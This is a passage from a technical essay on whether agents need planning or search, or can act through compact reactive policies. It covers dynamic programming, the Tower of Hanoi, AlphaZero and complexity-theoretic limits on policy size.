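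Each action in such a program normally brings about the condition of some rule higher up. A planner that works backward from a goal builds the same structure. It finds an action that would achieve the goal, works out what must be true for that action to work, and repeats the process for those conditions. The stored program is therefore much like a saved search. If none of its conditions holds, Nilsson suggests treating the search as unfinished and having the planner extend the program until it reaches a condition that does hold. The agent can also count how often it uses each part of the program and erase the parts it seldom needs. Nilsson presents these as ideas for future work, though he mentions early unpublished evidence that automatic planners could generate such programs effectively.

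This scheme depends on the agent noticing that it has no good response. Nilsson's agent notices because none of the conditions holds. A stored plan that is wrong gives no such signal, and Ginsberg thought the only effective remedy was to label the situations in which the planner should take over. A neural network has the same problem, because it returns an action whether or not the situation is familiar. In *Using Reactive Rules to Guide a Forward-Chaining Planner*, the switch depends on time instead. Reactive rules suggest actions, and the planner looks ahead to find the safest and most promising ones. If there is no time for that, the system performs a single action that the rules recommend.

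Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, rejected such mixtures. He and Philip Agre had built Pengi, a program that plays a video game without making plans, and he thought that joining a planner to a reactive system would "combine the worst features of both approaches". He considered planning so computationally demanding and reactive systems so short-sighted that they would be useless even together. Chapman accepted that many tasks require people to make and use plans, but he pointed out that people adapt a plan to the circumstances as they follow it, so the plan only has to specify what to do where the right course isn't clear. He objected to planning "as currently understood", and his objection is weaker if the reactive part can reduce the computation planning needs and planning can make the reactive part less short-sighted.

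### Policies and search that improve each other

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. When simulating continuations, the search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that it hasn't yet tried often. AlphaZero then chooses its move using probabilities based on how often the search tried each move from the current position. These probabilities are usually better than the network's own.

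After each game against itself, the program uses gradient descent to move the network's probabilities closer to those the search produced, and its estimates closer to the actual outcomes. The next search uses the improved network. Over many rounds, the network learns much of what earlier searches found, and new searches can find more. After training, AlphaZero needed to examine only about 80,000 chess positions per second to defeat Stockfish, a conventional program that examined 70 million.

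Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe the same cycle in more general terms. A slow expert, usually a tree search, finds strong sequences of moves from one position at a time. A fast apprentice, usually a neural network, learns to imitate the expert, generalizes its choices to other positions, and then guides its later searches. They tested parts of this cycle on the board game Hex, using a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on about 400,000 of the search's choices, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against the search. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97 percent of games against the original search. Adding the network cut the search's speed by about half, but doubling the number of simulations in the original search raised its win rate only to 56 percent.

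These results support both sides. The 81-cell board that Anthony and colleagues used has more than 10^14 possible positions after ten moves, so the network must have played mostly in positions absent from its training data. This is evidence against the premise that a stored mapping produces only what training put there. But the network learned from a search, and adding search made it much stronger still.

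Games with exact rules are also a favourable case for this kind of mixture, because the search can predict the result of every move perfectly. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, points out that AlphaZero's design learned chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The search method carried over between games, but the learned responses didn't. Because engineers supplied the search, AlphaZero shows that a mixture works well, but not that training alone would produce one.

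### Where the views part

One dispute is over whether to count action sequences or the situations that need a response. The combinatorial argument is based on sequences, and the maze robot has 10^18 of those over thirty moves. Defenders of reactive policies count situations, and the simplest maze has only 100. Schoppers's universal plans rest on the same idea, since a set of reactions can produce many different sequences.

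Counting situations helps less when there are many of them, as in the maze with thirty doors, and the dispute is then over how large a policy has to be. Ginsberg argued that its size must in general grow exponentially with the number of things the agent senses. Chapman answered that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because an image has so many pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small program can exploit, and Chapman wrote one, Blockhead, to solve a block-stacking problem that Ginsberg had thought too hard for a universal plan. The policy size needed may well differ from task to task.

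A small policy can still make mistakes. If it chooses wrongly once in a hundred steps, it will make about two mistakes in a task of 200 steps. It may still finish the task if it can recover from each mistake, but it may fail if a mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where more mistakes are likely. Search doesn't remove this problem, since an agent with a wrong model of its surroundings can compare plans carefully and still choose a bad one.

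The views also differ on whether skills recombine. A robot may have learned to fetch keys in some mazes and to avoid guards in others. If it can do both in a maze with keys and guards, it can complete a new sequence without planning it. If the two skills interfere, learning them separately won't be enough.

Supporters of reactive policies can also hope that greater capacity will replace search. A larger network with more training might immediately give the answer that a smaller one could reach only by looking ahead, as the Hex network did for a search of moderate size. Whether this works for long tasks depends on how fast the necessary capacity grows with the number of steps. If it doubled with every few extra steps, no practical network would be large enough.

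A network that succeeded without an attached search program wouldn't settle whether search is necessary, because it might have learned to search internally. Its success would support the combinatorial argument if it searched, and count against the argument if it used rules of thumb. Both kinds of network could choose the same actions, so researchers have to examine what the network computes before it acts, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

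## Why a policy needs an answer for each state and not for each sequence

The combinatorial argument starts from the number of possible sequences, which is about 10^18 for the robot's thirty moves in the maze. Mathematicians met the same problem in the 1950s when trying to find the best series of decisions for a factory or an investment programme. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) described the classical approach of considering every possible sequence of decisions, computing the return from each and taking the best. Even a moderate number of stages often made this impractical, which Bellman traced to "a demand for too much information". An agent only needs a rule that gives the next decision from the current state. It can apply the rule again after every step, so it doesn't need to work out its later decisions in advance.

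Bellman (1956), in *Dynamic Programming*, illustrates the reduction in problem size with a process that has ten stages and two decisions at each stage. Choosing the whole sequence at once is a problem with twenty variables, but finding a rule that gives the best decisions at a given stage in terms of the current situation is a problem with two. Bellman points out that such a rule is what people ordinarily mean by a policy.

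### The Markov property

This saving is possible only if the state is complete in the sense described earlier. Formally, a description of the state has the Markov property if, given the state s and the action a, the earlier history doesn't change the probability of the next state s′:

P(s′ | s, a, all earlier states and actions) = P(s′ | s, a)

The same must hold for rewards. In the maze with fixed walls, the robot might enter a certain cell from the north or from the west, after six moves or after twenty. The same moves from that cell always lead to the same places, so a shortest route to the exit is the same in every case, and the table needs only one row for the cell. The 10^18 sequences of thirty moves end in only 100 cells, an average of about 10^16 sequences per cell.

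Whether the Markov property holds depends on how we describe the state. In a simplified version of blackjack with an endless deck, a player needs to know only their own total, the dealer's visible card, and whether they hold an ace that can count as 11. This gives 200 states if we leave out totals below 12, where drawing another card is always safe. With a real deck, the cards already dealt change the odds of the next card, so the state must also include information about those cards to have the Markov property.

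### Working backward from the last move

Suppose the robot stays at the exit once it arrives, and scores 1 if it is there when its moves run out and 0 otherwise. Let V(s, n) be the highest score it can get from cell s with any sequence of n moves.

Each of those sequences consists of a first move followed by n − 1 others. We can therefore find the best continuation for each first move, then choose the first move with the best continuation. If move a leads to cell s′, the Markov property guarantees that the best continuation depends only on s′ and the number of moves left, so its score is V(s′, n − 1). This gives

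V(s, n) = max over a of V(s′, n − 1)

This is the form in Bellman's 1954 paper, where only the final state counts. If each step also brings a reward r, and the result of an action is partly a matter of chance, the equation becomes

V(s, n) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′, n − 1)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Researchers now call equations of this kind Bellman equations. They express what Bellman named the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to.

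Backward induction solves the equation by starting at the end. With no moves left, V is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. With one move left, V is also 1 in the cells next to the exit, and the table records the move from each of them into the exit. With two moves left, V is also 1 in the cells one step further away, and the table records a move from each of them to a cell that already has an answer. Each round checks four moves in each of 100 cells, so thirty rounds take 30 × 100 × 4 = 12,000 operations. Trying every thirty-move sequence instead, at a billion per second, would take about 36 years.

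| Moves in the task | Possible sequences | Operations in backward induction | Table entries for one exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10^18 | 12,000 | 100 |
| 60 | 10^36 | 24,000 | 100 |
| 90 | 10^54 | 36,000 | 100 |

Doubling the length of the task squares the number of sequences, but it only doubles the computation and leaves the table the same size. The shortest route to the exit of a 100-cell maze takes at most 99 moves, so 99 rounds are enough to find a move for every cell from which the robot can reach the exit.

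This is background planning, and it proves that a small table of correct moves exists, but a robot that had to learn the table from experience might still fail.

### Sequences that no table contains

Backward induction can also fill in the 10,000-entry table for every pair of current and target cells. This takes 100 × 12,000 = 1.2 million operations if no route is longer than thirty moves. Suppose a user then names five target cells for the robot to visit in order. There are 10^10 possible lists of five, and nearly all of them will be new to the robot. For each target, the robot looks up the move for its current cell, makes it, and repeats this from the next cell, which the table also covers, until it reaches the target. It visits all five targets by a sequence of moves that appears nowhere in the table and may never have occurred in training.

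In this example, two premises of the combinatorial argument are true and the conclusion is false. The sequence was not in training, and the table yields only what someone put into it. But the table contains moves for particular pairs of cell and target, and the robot has met no new pair. The inference from a new sequence to a missing answer is valid only if the sequence also involves a new state or goal.

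The table also handles accidents, as Schoppers's universal plan did with the baby. Suppose the floor is slippery and each move has a one in ten chance of leaving the robot where it was. A fixed sequence of thirty moves then goes as planned only about 4 percent of the time. After a failed move, a robot with a table looks up the same cell again and repeats the move.

The answers for different states do have to fit together. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, give an example in which each answer comes from a correct plan but the policy never succeeds. An everyday version is a robot that has to switch on a lamp in a room with a door that doesn't affect the lamp. When the door is open, a planner returns "close the door, then switch on the lamp". When the door is closed, it returns "open the door, then switch on the lamp". Either plan would work if the robot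 followed it to the end, but a policy that takes the first step of the plan for the current state will open and close the door forever.

The remedy is to take every answer from a shortest plan. If the shortest plan from the current state has twelve steps, its first action leads to a state from which the shortest plan has eleven, so the robot can't go round in circles. Backward induction prevents circling in the maze because it records each cell's move in the first round that reaches the cell.

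### A million moves from a short rule

A task can be easy even if its solution is very long. One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that the French mathematician Édouard Lucas invented in 1883. It has three pegs and a stack of n discs on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg by moving one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one.

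Before moving the largest disc, the player must move all the others out of its way, then move them back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n discs. *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata* (Allouche and Shallit, 2009) explains that no shorter solution exists. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. Researchers have since tested language models on solutions of that length.

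A two-line rule gives all of those moves. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always going round the pegs in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move between the other two pegs, which puts the smaller top disc onto the larger one or onto an empty peg. The correct direction depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even and on which peg should hold the finished stack. The player has to remember only that direction and whether the next move is odd or even, and never has to compare plans.

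Allouche and Shallit also describe a method that doesn't require looking at the discs. The move number, written in binary, is enough to determine the move. For example, halving 700,000 five times gives an odd number, so move 700,000 moves the sixth-smallest disc. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can work out the complete move from the binary digits. Its memory doesn't grow with the number of discs, although the move number it reads gets longer.

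The puzzle also shows that counting states can overestimate the size of a policy. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, so n discs have 3^n arrangements, or about 3.5 billion for twenty discs. A lookup table would need a row for each arrangement, while the rule is equally short for any number of discs.

This rule is for moving a whole stack from one peg to another, but compact methods also exist for arbitrary starting points and goals. *Shortest paths in the Tower of Hanoi graph and finite automata* (Romik, 2008) considers the shortest route between any two arrangements. With twenty discs there are about 10^19 pairs of arrangements, and the shortest route between a random pair takes about 550,000 moves on average. The only difficult decision is whether the largest disc that has to change pegs should move once, directly to its target, or twice, by way of the third peg. After that decision,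 a simple known procedure gives the rest of the route.

An earlier algorithm by Andreas Hinz calculated the lengths of both routes and chose the shorter one, which is a very small search in the narrow sense. Romik replaced it with a finite-state machine that reads the positions of the discs in the two arrangements, from the largest relevant disc downward, until the choice is clear. On average it reads fewer than two discs, and it doesn't calculate the length of either route. The same choice can therefore be made by comparing routes or by applying a direct rule.

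Planning researchers get similar savings from macros, which are sequences of actions that a planner stores and reuses as single actions. The algorithm in *On-the-fly Macros* (2008) handles the Tower of Hanoi efficiently because it returns a compact description of the solution instead of writing out each move. In *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014), a program solved the puzzle with ten discs using 27 macros. In another test, a robot had to carry balls through a maze of 967 rooms. The program took 1.5 seconds to plan about 300 actions for one ball, and only 2.9 seconds to plan about 300,000 actions for 1,000 balls.

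These tasks are full of repetition, but not every long plan is. In *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2014) prove that the results for macros don't extend to planning problems in general. Their limits apply both to representations that let an agent efficiently read the actions in order and to those that let it go directly to any action. The Tower of Hanoi, which has compact representations of both kinds, shows that long solutions aren't always hard to produce, but it gives no reason to expect a short rule for every long task.

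### Where the exponential growth returns

The maze needs only 100 answers because its state is a single position. Many tasks have a factored state, made up of the values of several variables. With n true-or-false variables, there are up to 2^n states. Ginsberg used this count to argue against universal plans, assuming that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action.

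In the maze with thirty doors, a training run of a billion steps could visit at most 1 percent of the states, so a robot that starts with the doors randomly arranged will probably start in a state it never visited in training. Backward induction over thirty moves would take about 10^13 operations. With 54 or more doors, the maze has more states than there are thirty-move sequences, so counting states instead of sequences no longer makes the problem smaller.

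A convenient description of the state can make a small policy possible, but someone or something has to produce that description. One of Ginsberg's examples was a task of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 362,880 possible situations. Nilsson had written a universal plan for it, but the plan relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to uncover another. Ginsberg replied that a plan was hardly surprising with sensors like these, since they had already solved much of the problem. The same objection applies to a neural network whose final layers contain a simple rule, because the earlier layers may have done a great deal of computation to find the quantities the rule uses.

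If the robot can't observe its complete state, the right move may depend on everything it has seen and done so far, so the number of cases a policy must cover can again grow with the length of the sequence. Suppose it has four possible moves at each step and gets one of two sensor readings after each move. After thirty moves there are 8^30 possible histories, or about 10^27. That is about a billion times the number of move sequences, and far too many for a table with a row for each history.

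A policy with memory can avoid this if its summary of the history is enough for choosing actions. If the robot has a map but doesn't know where it started, it can keep a list of the cells it might be in and cross some off after each reading. When chance is involved, it needs a probability for each cell. These summaries restore the Markov property, but a maze of 100 cells has about 10^30 possible lists. Some tasks allow a much smaller summary. A player who solves the Tower of Hanoi with closed eyes only has to count the moves, which takes twenty binary digits for twenty discs. Card counters in blackjack keep a running total instead of remembering every card, which loses some accuracy.

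New goals cause a similar increase. Jonsson and colleagues define a universal plan for one goal at a time, while a goal-conditioned policy has to cover every goal. If there are thirty doors, and a user might want each one open, want it shut, or not care, there are 3^30 possible goals, or about 200 trillion. Different goals may require different moves from the same state.

If the rules can change, as when a robot faces a new maze, the policy needs them as an input. A 10 by 10 grid has 180 places where a wall could stand between neighbouring cells, so there are about 10^54 possible layouts, and a table for one layout may be useless in the next. A policy that works in any maze therefore needs the layout as an input. If nobody provides a map, the layout is hidden information that the robot has to discover.

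Once the layout is an input, a policy can differ little from a planner. Jonsson and colleagues describe a program that receives the rules, the goal and the current state, finds a shortest plan, and outputs only its first action. The program is the same size for every problem and counts as a policy, but it searches before each step. In the maze, the robot could run backward induction as soon as it received a new map. That would be planning at decision time, but it would take thousands of operations rather than 10^18. Even an agent that has to plan may therefore need far fewer operations than there are sequences.

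### The argument about new states and goals

Defenders of the combinatorial argument can restate it without counting sequences. In a varied enough world, a capable agent will meet states, goals or rules that training did not cover. Its stored responses may not provide the right action in those cases, so it has to find one by search.

Restated in terms of states, the argument still involves exponential growth, but now in the number of variables, including hidden facts and features of the goal or the rules. It still rules out lookup tables, but to rule out policies that compute their answers, it still needs another premise about how badly they generalize or how large they would have to be.

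Length alone is no longer evidence that a task needs search. The Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs takes about a million moves, all of which follow from a short rule. The scrambling game described earlier lasts only ten turns, but no known rule gives its winning moves. A longer task can still be harder because the agent has more chances to enter an unfamiliar state. If the restated argument is right, agents that don't search should fail on short tasks with many interacting variables before they fail on long tasks whose states are all familiar.

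## Limits on how small a complete policy can be

The restated argument needs a premise about how large a policy must be when its state has many variables. In 1989, Ginsberg offered one by comparing the number of possible policies with the number of circuits that could implement them.

### Counting policies and circuits

Suppose a robot has n sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1, and only has to decide whether to act. The sensors can distinguish 2^n situations, and a policy assigns a yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2^n) possible policies. Three sensors allow 256 policies. Each further sensor doubles the number of situations and therefore squares the number of policies, so four sensors allow 65,536 and five allow more than four billion.

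Ginsberg imagines building each policy out of gates, which turn two input bits into one output bit. A gate gives 0 or 1 for each of the four possible input pairs, so there are 16 types. Describing a circuit of g gates means giving the type of each gate, the source of each of its two inputs, and the signal that triggers each of the a possible actions. Each input or trigger can come from any of the n sensors or g gates, so there are at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g+a) circuits of g gates.

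Each circuit carries out only one policy, so a small number of circuits can't cover a large number of policies. With 30 sensors, the circuits of ten million gates cover fewer than one policy in 2^500,000,000. Ginsberg's formula also gives the approximate number of gates at which there are finally enough circuits for a typical policy to have one:

| Sensors | Situations | Gates for a typical yes-or-no policy |
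|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 20 million |
| 60 | 10^18 | 10^16 |
| 100 | 10^30 | 7 × 10^27 |

Ginsberg concludes that the number of gates is on the order of 2^n. The figures in the table are lower by a factor of roughly 2n, which matters little when the number of gates nearly doubles with every added sensor. Engineers could easily build a circuit of 20 million gates, but not one of 10^27. Ginsberg also doubts that accepting approximately correct actions would help much, because even deciding whether to act needs a circuit of this size.

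Chapman could extend this reasoning to vision because the count doesn't depend on sensors or actions. It applies to arbitrary functions, and would also rule out ordinary business data processing. But in real tasks, many conceivable inputs never occur, and a system can sort the rest into a few categories with little computation. Chapman also cites a result by John Tsotsos that vision without memory would need exponentially large circuits to handle every possible image, but that a little memory reduces this to a size proportional to the number of pixels.

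Ginsberg noticed that a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so the counting argument seems to rule out planning as well. He answered that people do solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that programs might imitate them. He called this answer delicate because it assumes that the environment behaves predictably. But a predictable environment would also allow smaller policies, so the counting argument gives no reason to prefer a planner.

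Counting also can't show that a problem with a short description needs a large policy. The rules of a maze with thirty doors, for example, fit on a few pages. If a problem's rules and goal must fit into 10,000 bits, there are at most 2^10,000 such problems. Circuits of 10,000 gates can carry out far more policies than that, so there are enough small policies for each problem to have its own.

### Policies that are both small and fast

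Jonsson and Bäckström published a theorem in 1996 that limits how small a policy can be, and a fuller version with Haslum followed in 2000. The theorem assumes that a policy need only reach the goal eventually, by any route, from every state from which the goal can be reached. For planning problems in general, no policy can meet even this standard if its size and its computing time per action are both polynomial in the length of the problem's description, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

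A quantity is polynomial in n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^3. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. The standard example is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three parts, such as "x1 is true or x4 is false or x7 is true", and is satisfied if at least one part holds. A computer can check a proposed choice in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds a satisfying choice when one exists.

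The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every". One example at the second level is whether there is an opening move that works against every reply. The hierarchy collapses if, above some level, further alternations add no power. Most complexity theorists believe that it doesn't collapse.

The proof also uses advice strings. A machine with advice receives, along with its input, an extra string that depends only on the input's length. This string must exist but need not be computable. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that if polynomial-length advice let machines answer every NP question in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

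To see how a policy could serve as advice, picture a control panel with a switch for each of n variables and a lamp for each possible clause. With ten variables, there are at most 20^3 = 8,000 lamps. The robot can set each switch to true or false, but only once. It can light a lamp when one of the clause's three parts holds. Its goal is to light every lamp. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any 3SAT question with ten variables. Start the panel with the lamps off for clauses in the question and on for all the others.
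2. The robot can light every lamp exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause.
3. No action can be undone, so any solution takes at most 8,020 actions, or 8n^3 + 2n in general.
4. Suppose that for each n there were a small, fast policy that always reached the goal when it could. Running it for at most 8n^3 + 2n steps would answer the question in polynomial time.
5. The panel's rules and goal are the same for every question with n variables, because the question only changes the starting lamps. The policy therefore depends only on n and counts as an advice string.
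6. Since every NP question can be translated into 3SAT, the result of Karp and Lipton implies that the hierarchy collapses.

An advice string can represent the result of any training, because however long an engineer trains a policy for one panel, and however much search the training includes, the result is a string of parameters. If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, no string of polynomial length will let the policy choose correctly and quickly from every solvable start. This supports the claim that preparation can't always replace computation at the time of acting, even when the goal and the rules never change.

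Every solution to the panel takes a polynomial number of actions, so the difficulty doesn't come from long solutions. Bart Selman had earlier ruled out small, fast policies that always find a shortest plan. Jonsson and colleagues rule out small, fast policies that always find a plan of any length, even when every action has at most two preconditions and no action makes a true fact false.

### Whether the assumption still stands

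The theorem rests on an assumption that nobody has proved or refuted. In late November 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a related conjecture about the permanent, a function computed from a square table of numbers using the formula for the determinant without its minus signs. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post about Anthropic's proof on the blog Computational Complexity, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n by n table grows faster than any polynomial in n.

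Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have regarded this conjecture as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It makes the assumption behind the theorem look somewhat safer, but it concerns arithmetic on numbers, whereas the theorem depends on circuits of true-or-false gates. In a news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an Oxford researcher says that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods.

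Even a proof that P differs from NP would not rule out a small complete policy. Small circuits for 3SAT might still exist that no efficient program can construct, and a policy could be such a circuit.

### Giving up one of the limits

If the policy can be any size, the problem is easy in principle. A designer can work out the right action for every state and store the answers in a decision tree, which tests one variable at each branch. For a state with 30 variables, the robot reaches the answer after 30 tests, but the tree has more than a billion endpoints.

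If the policy may take any amount of time, it can be the short program described earlier, which finds a shortest plan before every step and returns the plan's first action. Jonsson and colleagues show that this program needs only polynomial memory, although as far as anyone knows it takes exponential time. A table can also solve every panel, but it uses exponential space.

Jonsson and colleagues also tried choosing actions at random, but only in symmetric problems, where the robot can always undo its last action. A robot that wanders at random in such a problem can't get permanently stuck, and the average number of moves it needs to reach a reachable goal is at most the number of states times the number of links between them. The 100-cell maze has at most 180 links between neighbouring cells, so the average is at most 18,000 moves. If the robot hasn't found the exit after 180,000 moves, it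 can report that there is no route, with at most a 10 percent chance of missing one that exists.

This policy is very small and chooses each step quickly, but it can take an enormous number of steps. If the maze has thirty doors that the robot can open and shut, the same bound exceeds 10^22 moves. The theorem does not apply to the random policy because the robot can undo its mistakes, whereas a wrongly set switch on the control panel can leave a lamp dark forever. The policy searches by acting in the world instead of by computing internally, so it is useful only if mistakes are minor as well as reversible.

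Neither the random method nor Graphplan, a fast planner of the 1990s, was consistently faster in tests. Graphplan clearly did better at stacking blocks, but the random method solved larger versions of a puzzle with exponentially long solutions. In that puzzle, the robot has at most two actions to choose from, and one of them leads towards the goal. In block stacking, only one of many possible moves is useful in the worst case. Jonsson and colleagues tentatively suggest that the share of good choices matters more to a random policy than the length of the plan.

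### Short plans and large policies

A policy for the control panel has to cover a great many starting states. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) prove in *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans* that writing down a single plan, for only the state the agent is in, can be just as hard.

The construction turns each 3SAT question into a planning problem that always has a solution. The agent must use its first action to declare whether the clauses can all be satisfied, and its remaining actions to prove that answer. It proves that they can by setting the variables and pointing to a true part of each clause. Proving that they can't requires going through all 2^n ways to set the n variables and pointing to a false clause for each, which takes more than a billion steps with 30 variables.

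An agent that makes the wrong declaration can never finish, so the first action of any successful plan answers the question. If a method could return that action in polynomial time for every such problem, P would equal NP. This holds whether or not the method searches, and even if it never produces the rest of the plan.

Bäckström and Jonsson also describe an n-bit counter with two interchangeable actions for every step. It has 2^(2^n − 1) shortest plans, so identifying one of them can take exponentially many bits. Most of these plans therefore have no short description, for much the same reason that most of Ginsberg's policies have no small circuit. But an agent needs only one plan, and it may be able to choose one with a simple pattern.

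Either a plan or a policy can be the easier one to write down, depending on the problem. In *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson point out that every solvable start of the control panel has a plan of at most 8n^3 + 2n actions, but no small, fast policy covers all the starts unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. They also describe problems in which a small policy immediately gives the next action from the current state, but no equally compact description lets an agent jump straight to the millionth action of the plan. An agent that can follow the policy from one state to the next doesn't need to jump ahead.

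### Policies that only have to be good

Failing to find a perfect policy may not matter if a small policy can be nearly as good. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) considers factored decision problems in which the results of actions partly depend on chance. Its main example starts with a random list of clauses over n variables. The agent bets on whether any choice of values satisfies every clause, and then the variables are given random values. A bet on "no" always earns a reward of 2. A bet on "yes" earns 2^(n+1) if the random values satisfy every clause and 1 if they don't.

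If no values satisfy the clauses, a bet on "yes" earns a reward of only 1. If at least one of the 2^n possible choices of values does, the bet's average reward is just under 3 or higher. The best bet therefore always gives the answer to the 3SAT question. The bet is the only real decision in the task, because the best policy takes the same actions before and after it every time.

Liberatore lets the agent study the rules in advance for as long as it likes, provided its notes are of polynomial length. If such notes were always enough to find the best action quickly, the polynomial hierarchy would again collapse. However, this result only covers policies that are exactly optimal. With ten variables, the list has thousands of random clauses and is almost never satisfiable, so an agent that always bet on "no" would lose much less than a billionth of the available reward.

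*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, proves that some factored problems have no short policy that is close to optimal. Researchers already knew that it can be hard to compute a good policy from the rules of a factored problem, but that left open whether a short one exists. For example, a colouring of a network with three colours is easy to write down even when it is hard to find.

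Their proof uses a game between Arthur, who can flip coins but has limited time, and Merlin, who can compute anything. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is "yes". PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory and any amount of time. Complexity theorists have proved that, for every question in PSPACE, Merlin can convince Arthur if the answer is "yes" and almost always fails if it is "no".

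Allender and colleagues turn the game into a decision problem. The state is the content of Arthur's memory, and the agent chooses Merlin's messages and is rewarded only when Arthur is convinced. The rules are simple, since each variable depends on only a few others from the step before. If a small circuit could play Merlin even moderately well, Arthur could use it as advice in place of Merlin and answer any PSPACE question in polynomial time.

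Assuming that this is impossible, there are problems of this kind in which no polynomial-size policy earns even a small fraction, such as 1/n^3, of the best possible reward. The assumption is also safer than Liberatore's, because every NP question is in PSPACE. Allender and colleagues add that they can choose the problems so that every small policy does very badly in a non-negligible share of states. Some of these limits therefore apply to imperfect policies and to more than a few unusual states. But they still depend on problems that encode very hard computations, and the proofs don't show how many practical tasks are like that.

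### Simple worlds with complicated best actions

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) construct a world that looks much simpler in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its state is a single number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Both of its two actions remove the first digit after the point and shift the others one place to the left. One action also adds a small amount that, ignoring carrying, flips the digit now in place H, where H is the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The reward is about 1 when the first digit is 1, and about 0 otherwise.

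Each digit eventually reaches the front, so the agent does best with as many 1s as possible. The best policy takes the flipping action if digit H + 1 is 0. This digit alternates between 0 and 1 as the state rises from 0 to 1, which divides the policy into 2^(H+1) pieces. With γ = 0.9, the horizon H is 10 and the policy has 2,048 pieces, while the graph of each action's effect has at most three straight pieces.

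Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92 percent of the best reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so a network with a fixed number of layers must be exponentially wide to represent such a policy. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) extends this kind of result to a broad class of problems. In these problems, small circuits of fixed depth can compute the rules and rewards, but computing the best Q(s,a) values at fixed depth takes exponentially large circuits.

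Dong and colleagues' theorem depends on its limit on depth, so it applies to shallow networks and not to reactive policies in general. In their world, the best policy has to read one digit, which takes about H doublings of the state. A deep network can do one doubling in each layer without comparing any plans. They acknowledge that a model with H layers can represent the best Q-function, although they found such a model hard to train even in a toy environment.

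Planning can make up for a simpler network. If the agent looks k steps ahead and then uses a learned Q-function for the rest, the function needs 2^k times fewer pieces. With a horizon of 10, looking five steps ahead reduces the requirement from about 2,000 pieces to 64. But a planner that tries every sequence has to examine 2^5 = 32 of them before each action, so planning time grows by the same factor that the function shrinks.

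To see whether such worlds are common, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 at random, each with a horizon of 10 and rules of at most four pieces. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6 percent of them. When they used a second method, designed to produce rules that fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 percent of the worlds.

Dong and colleagues then trained networks on a world whose best policy has 765 pieces and whose best Q-function has about 40,000. After a million practice runs, a two-layer network with 16,384 hidden units fell short of the best reward, while planning three steps ahead with learned rules came close to it. They attribute the network's failure to its limited capacity, but part of the failure was probably in the training. A two-layer network of that width can represent up to 16,385 pieces, which is too few for the exact Q-function but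 more than enough for one that gives the right action everywhere.

Planning four steps ahead greatly improved a simulated humanoid's performance but helped little in simpler robot environments. Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic environments whose best Q-function was too complex for even a large network to represent. They tested tasks such as turning a cube in a robot hand and moving objects with a robot arm, but found no such environment. With enough training, networks matched the best known performance without planning. Adding planning then gave no further improvement, although it had helped the networks learn from less experience. Most of these tasks involved continuous movement, so the results are weak evidence about tasks with many interacting obstacles. But they show that a policy can be small in practice even when theory allows it to be huge.

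### More computation is not always search

On the control panel, an agent that searches for a polynomial amount of time before each action does no better than a reactive policy. Its search program needs only the current state to choose an action, so the program is itself a small, fast policy and the theorem applies to it. With 100 switches, there are about 10^30 possible settings, and a search that tries a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer searches are much faster on many lists of clauses, but a policy can also exploit the patterns that make those lists easy.

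The theorems therefore show that some problems need either a very large policy or a great deal of computation per decision, but not that the computation must consist of comparing plans. The robot could use deduction, for example by noticing that two parts of a clause are already false, so the third must be true. It could also pass the state through a network with very many layers. The proofs depend only on the size of the policy and the number of steps in its computation, so they don't distinguish between these methods.

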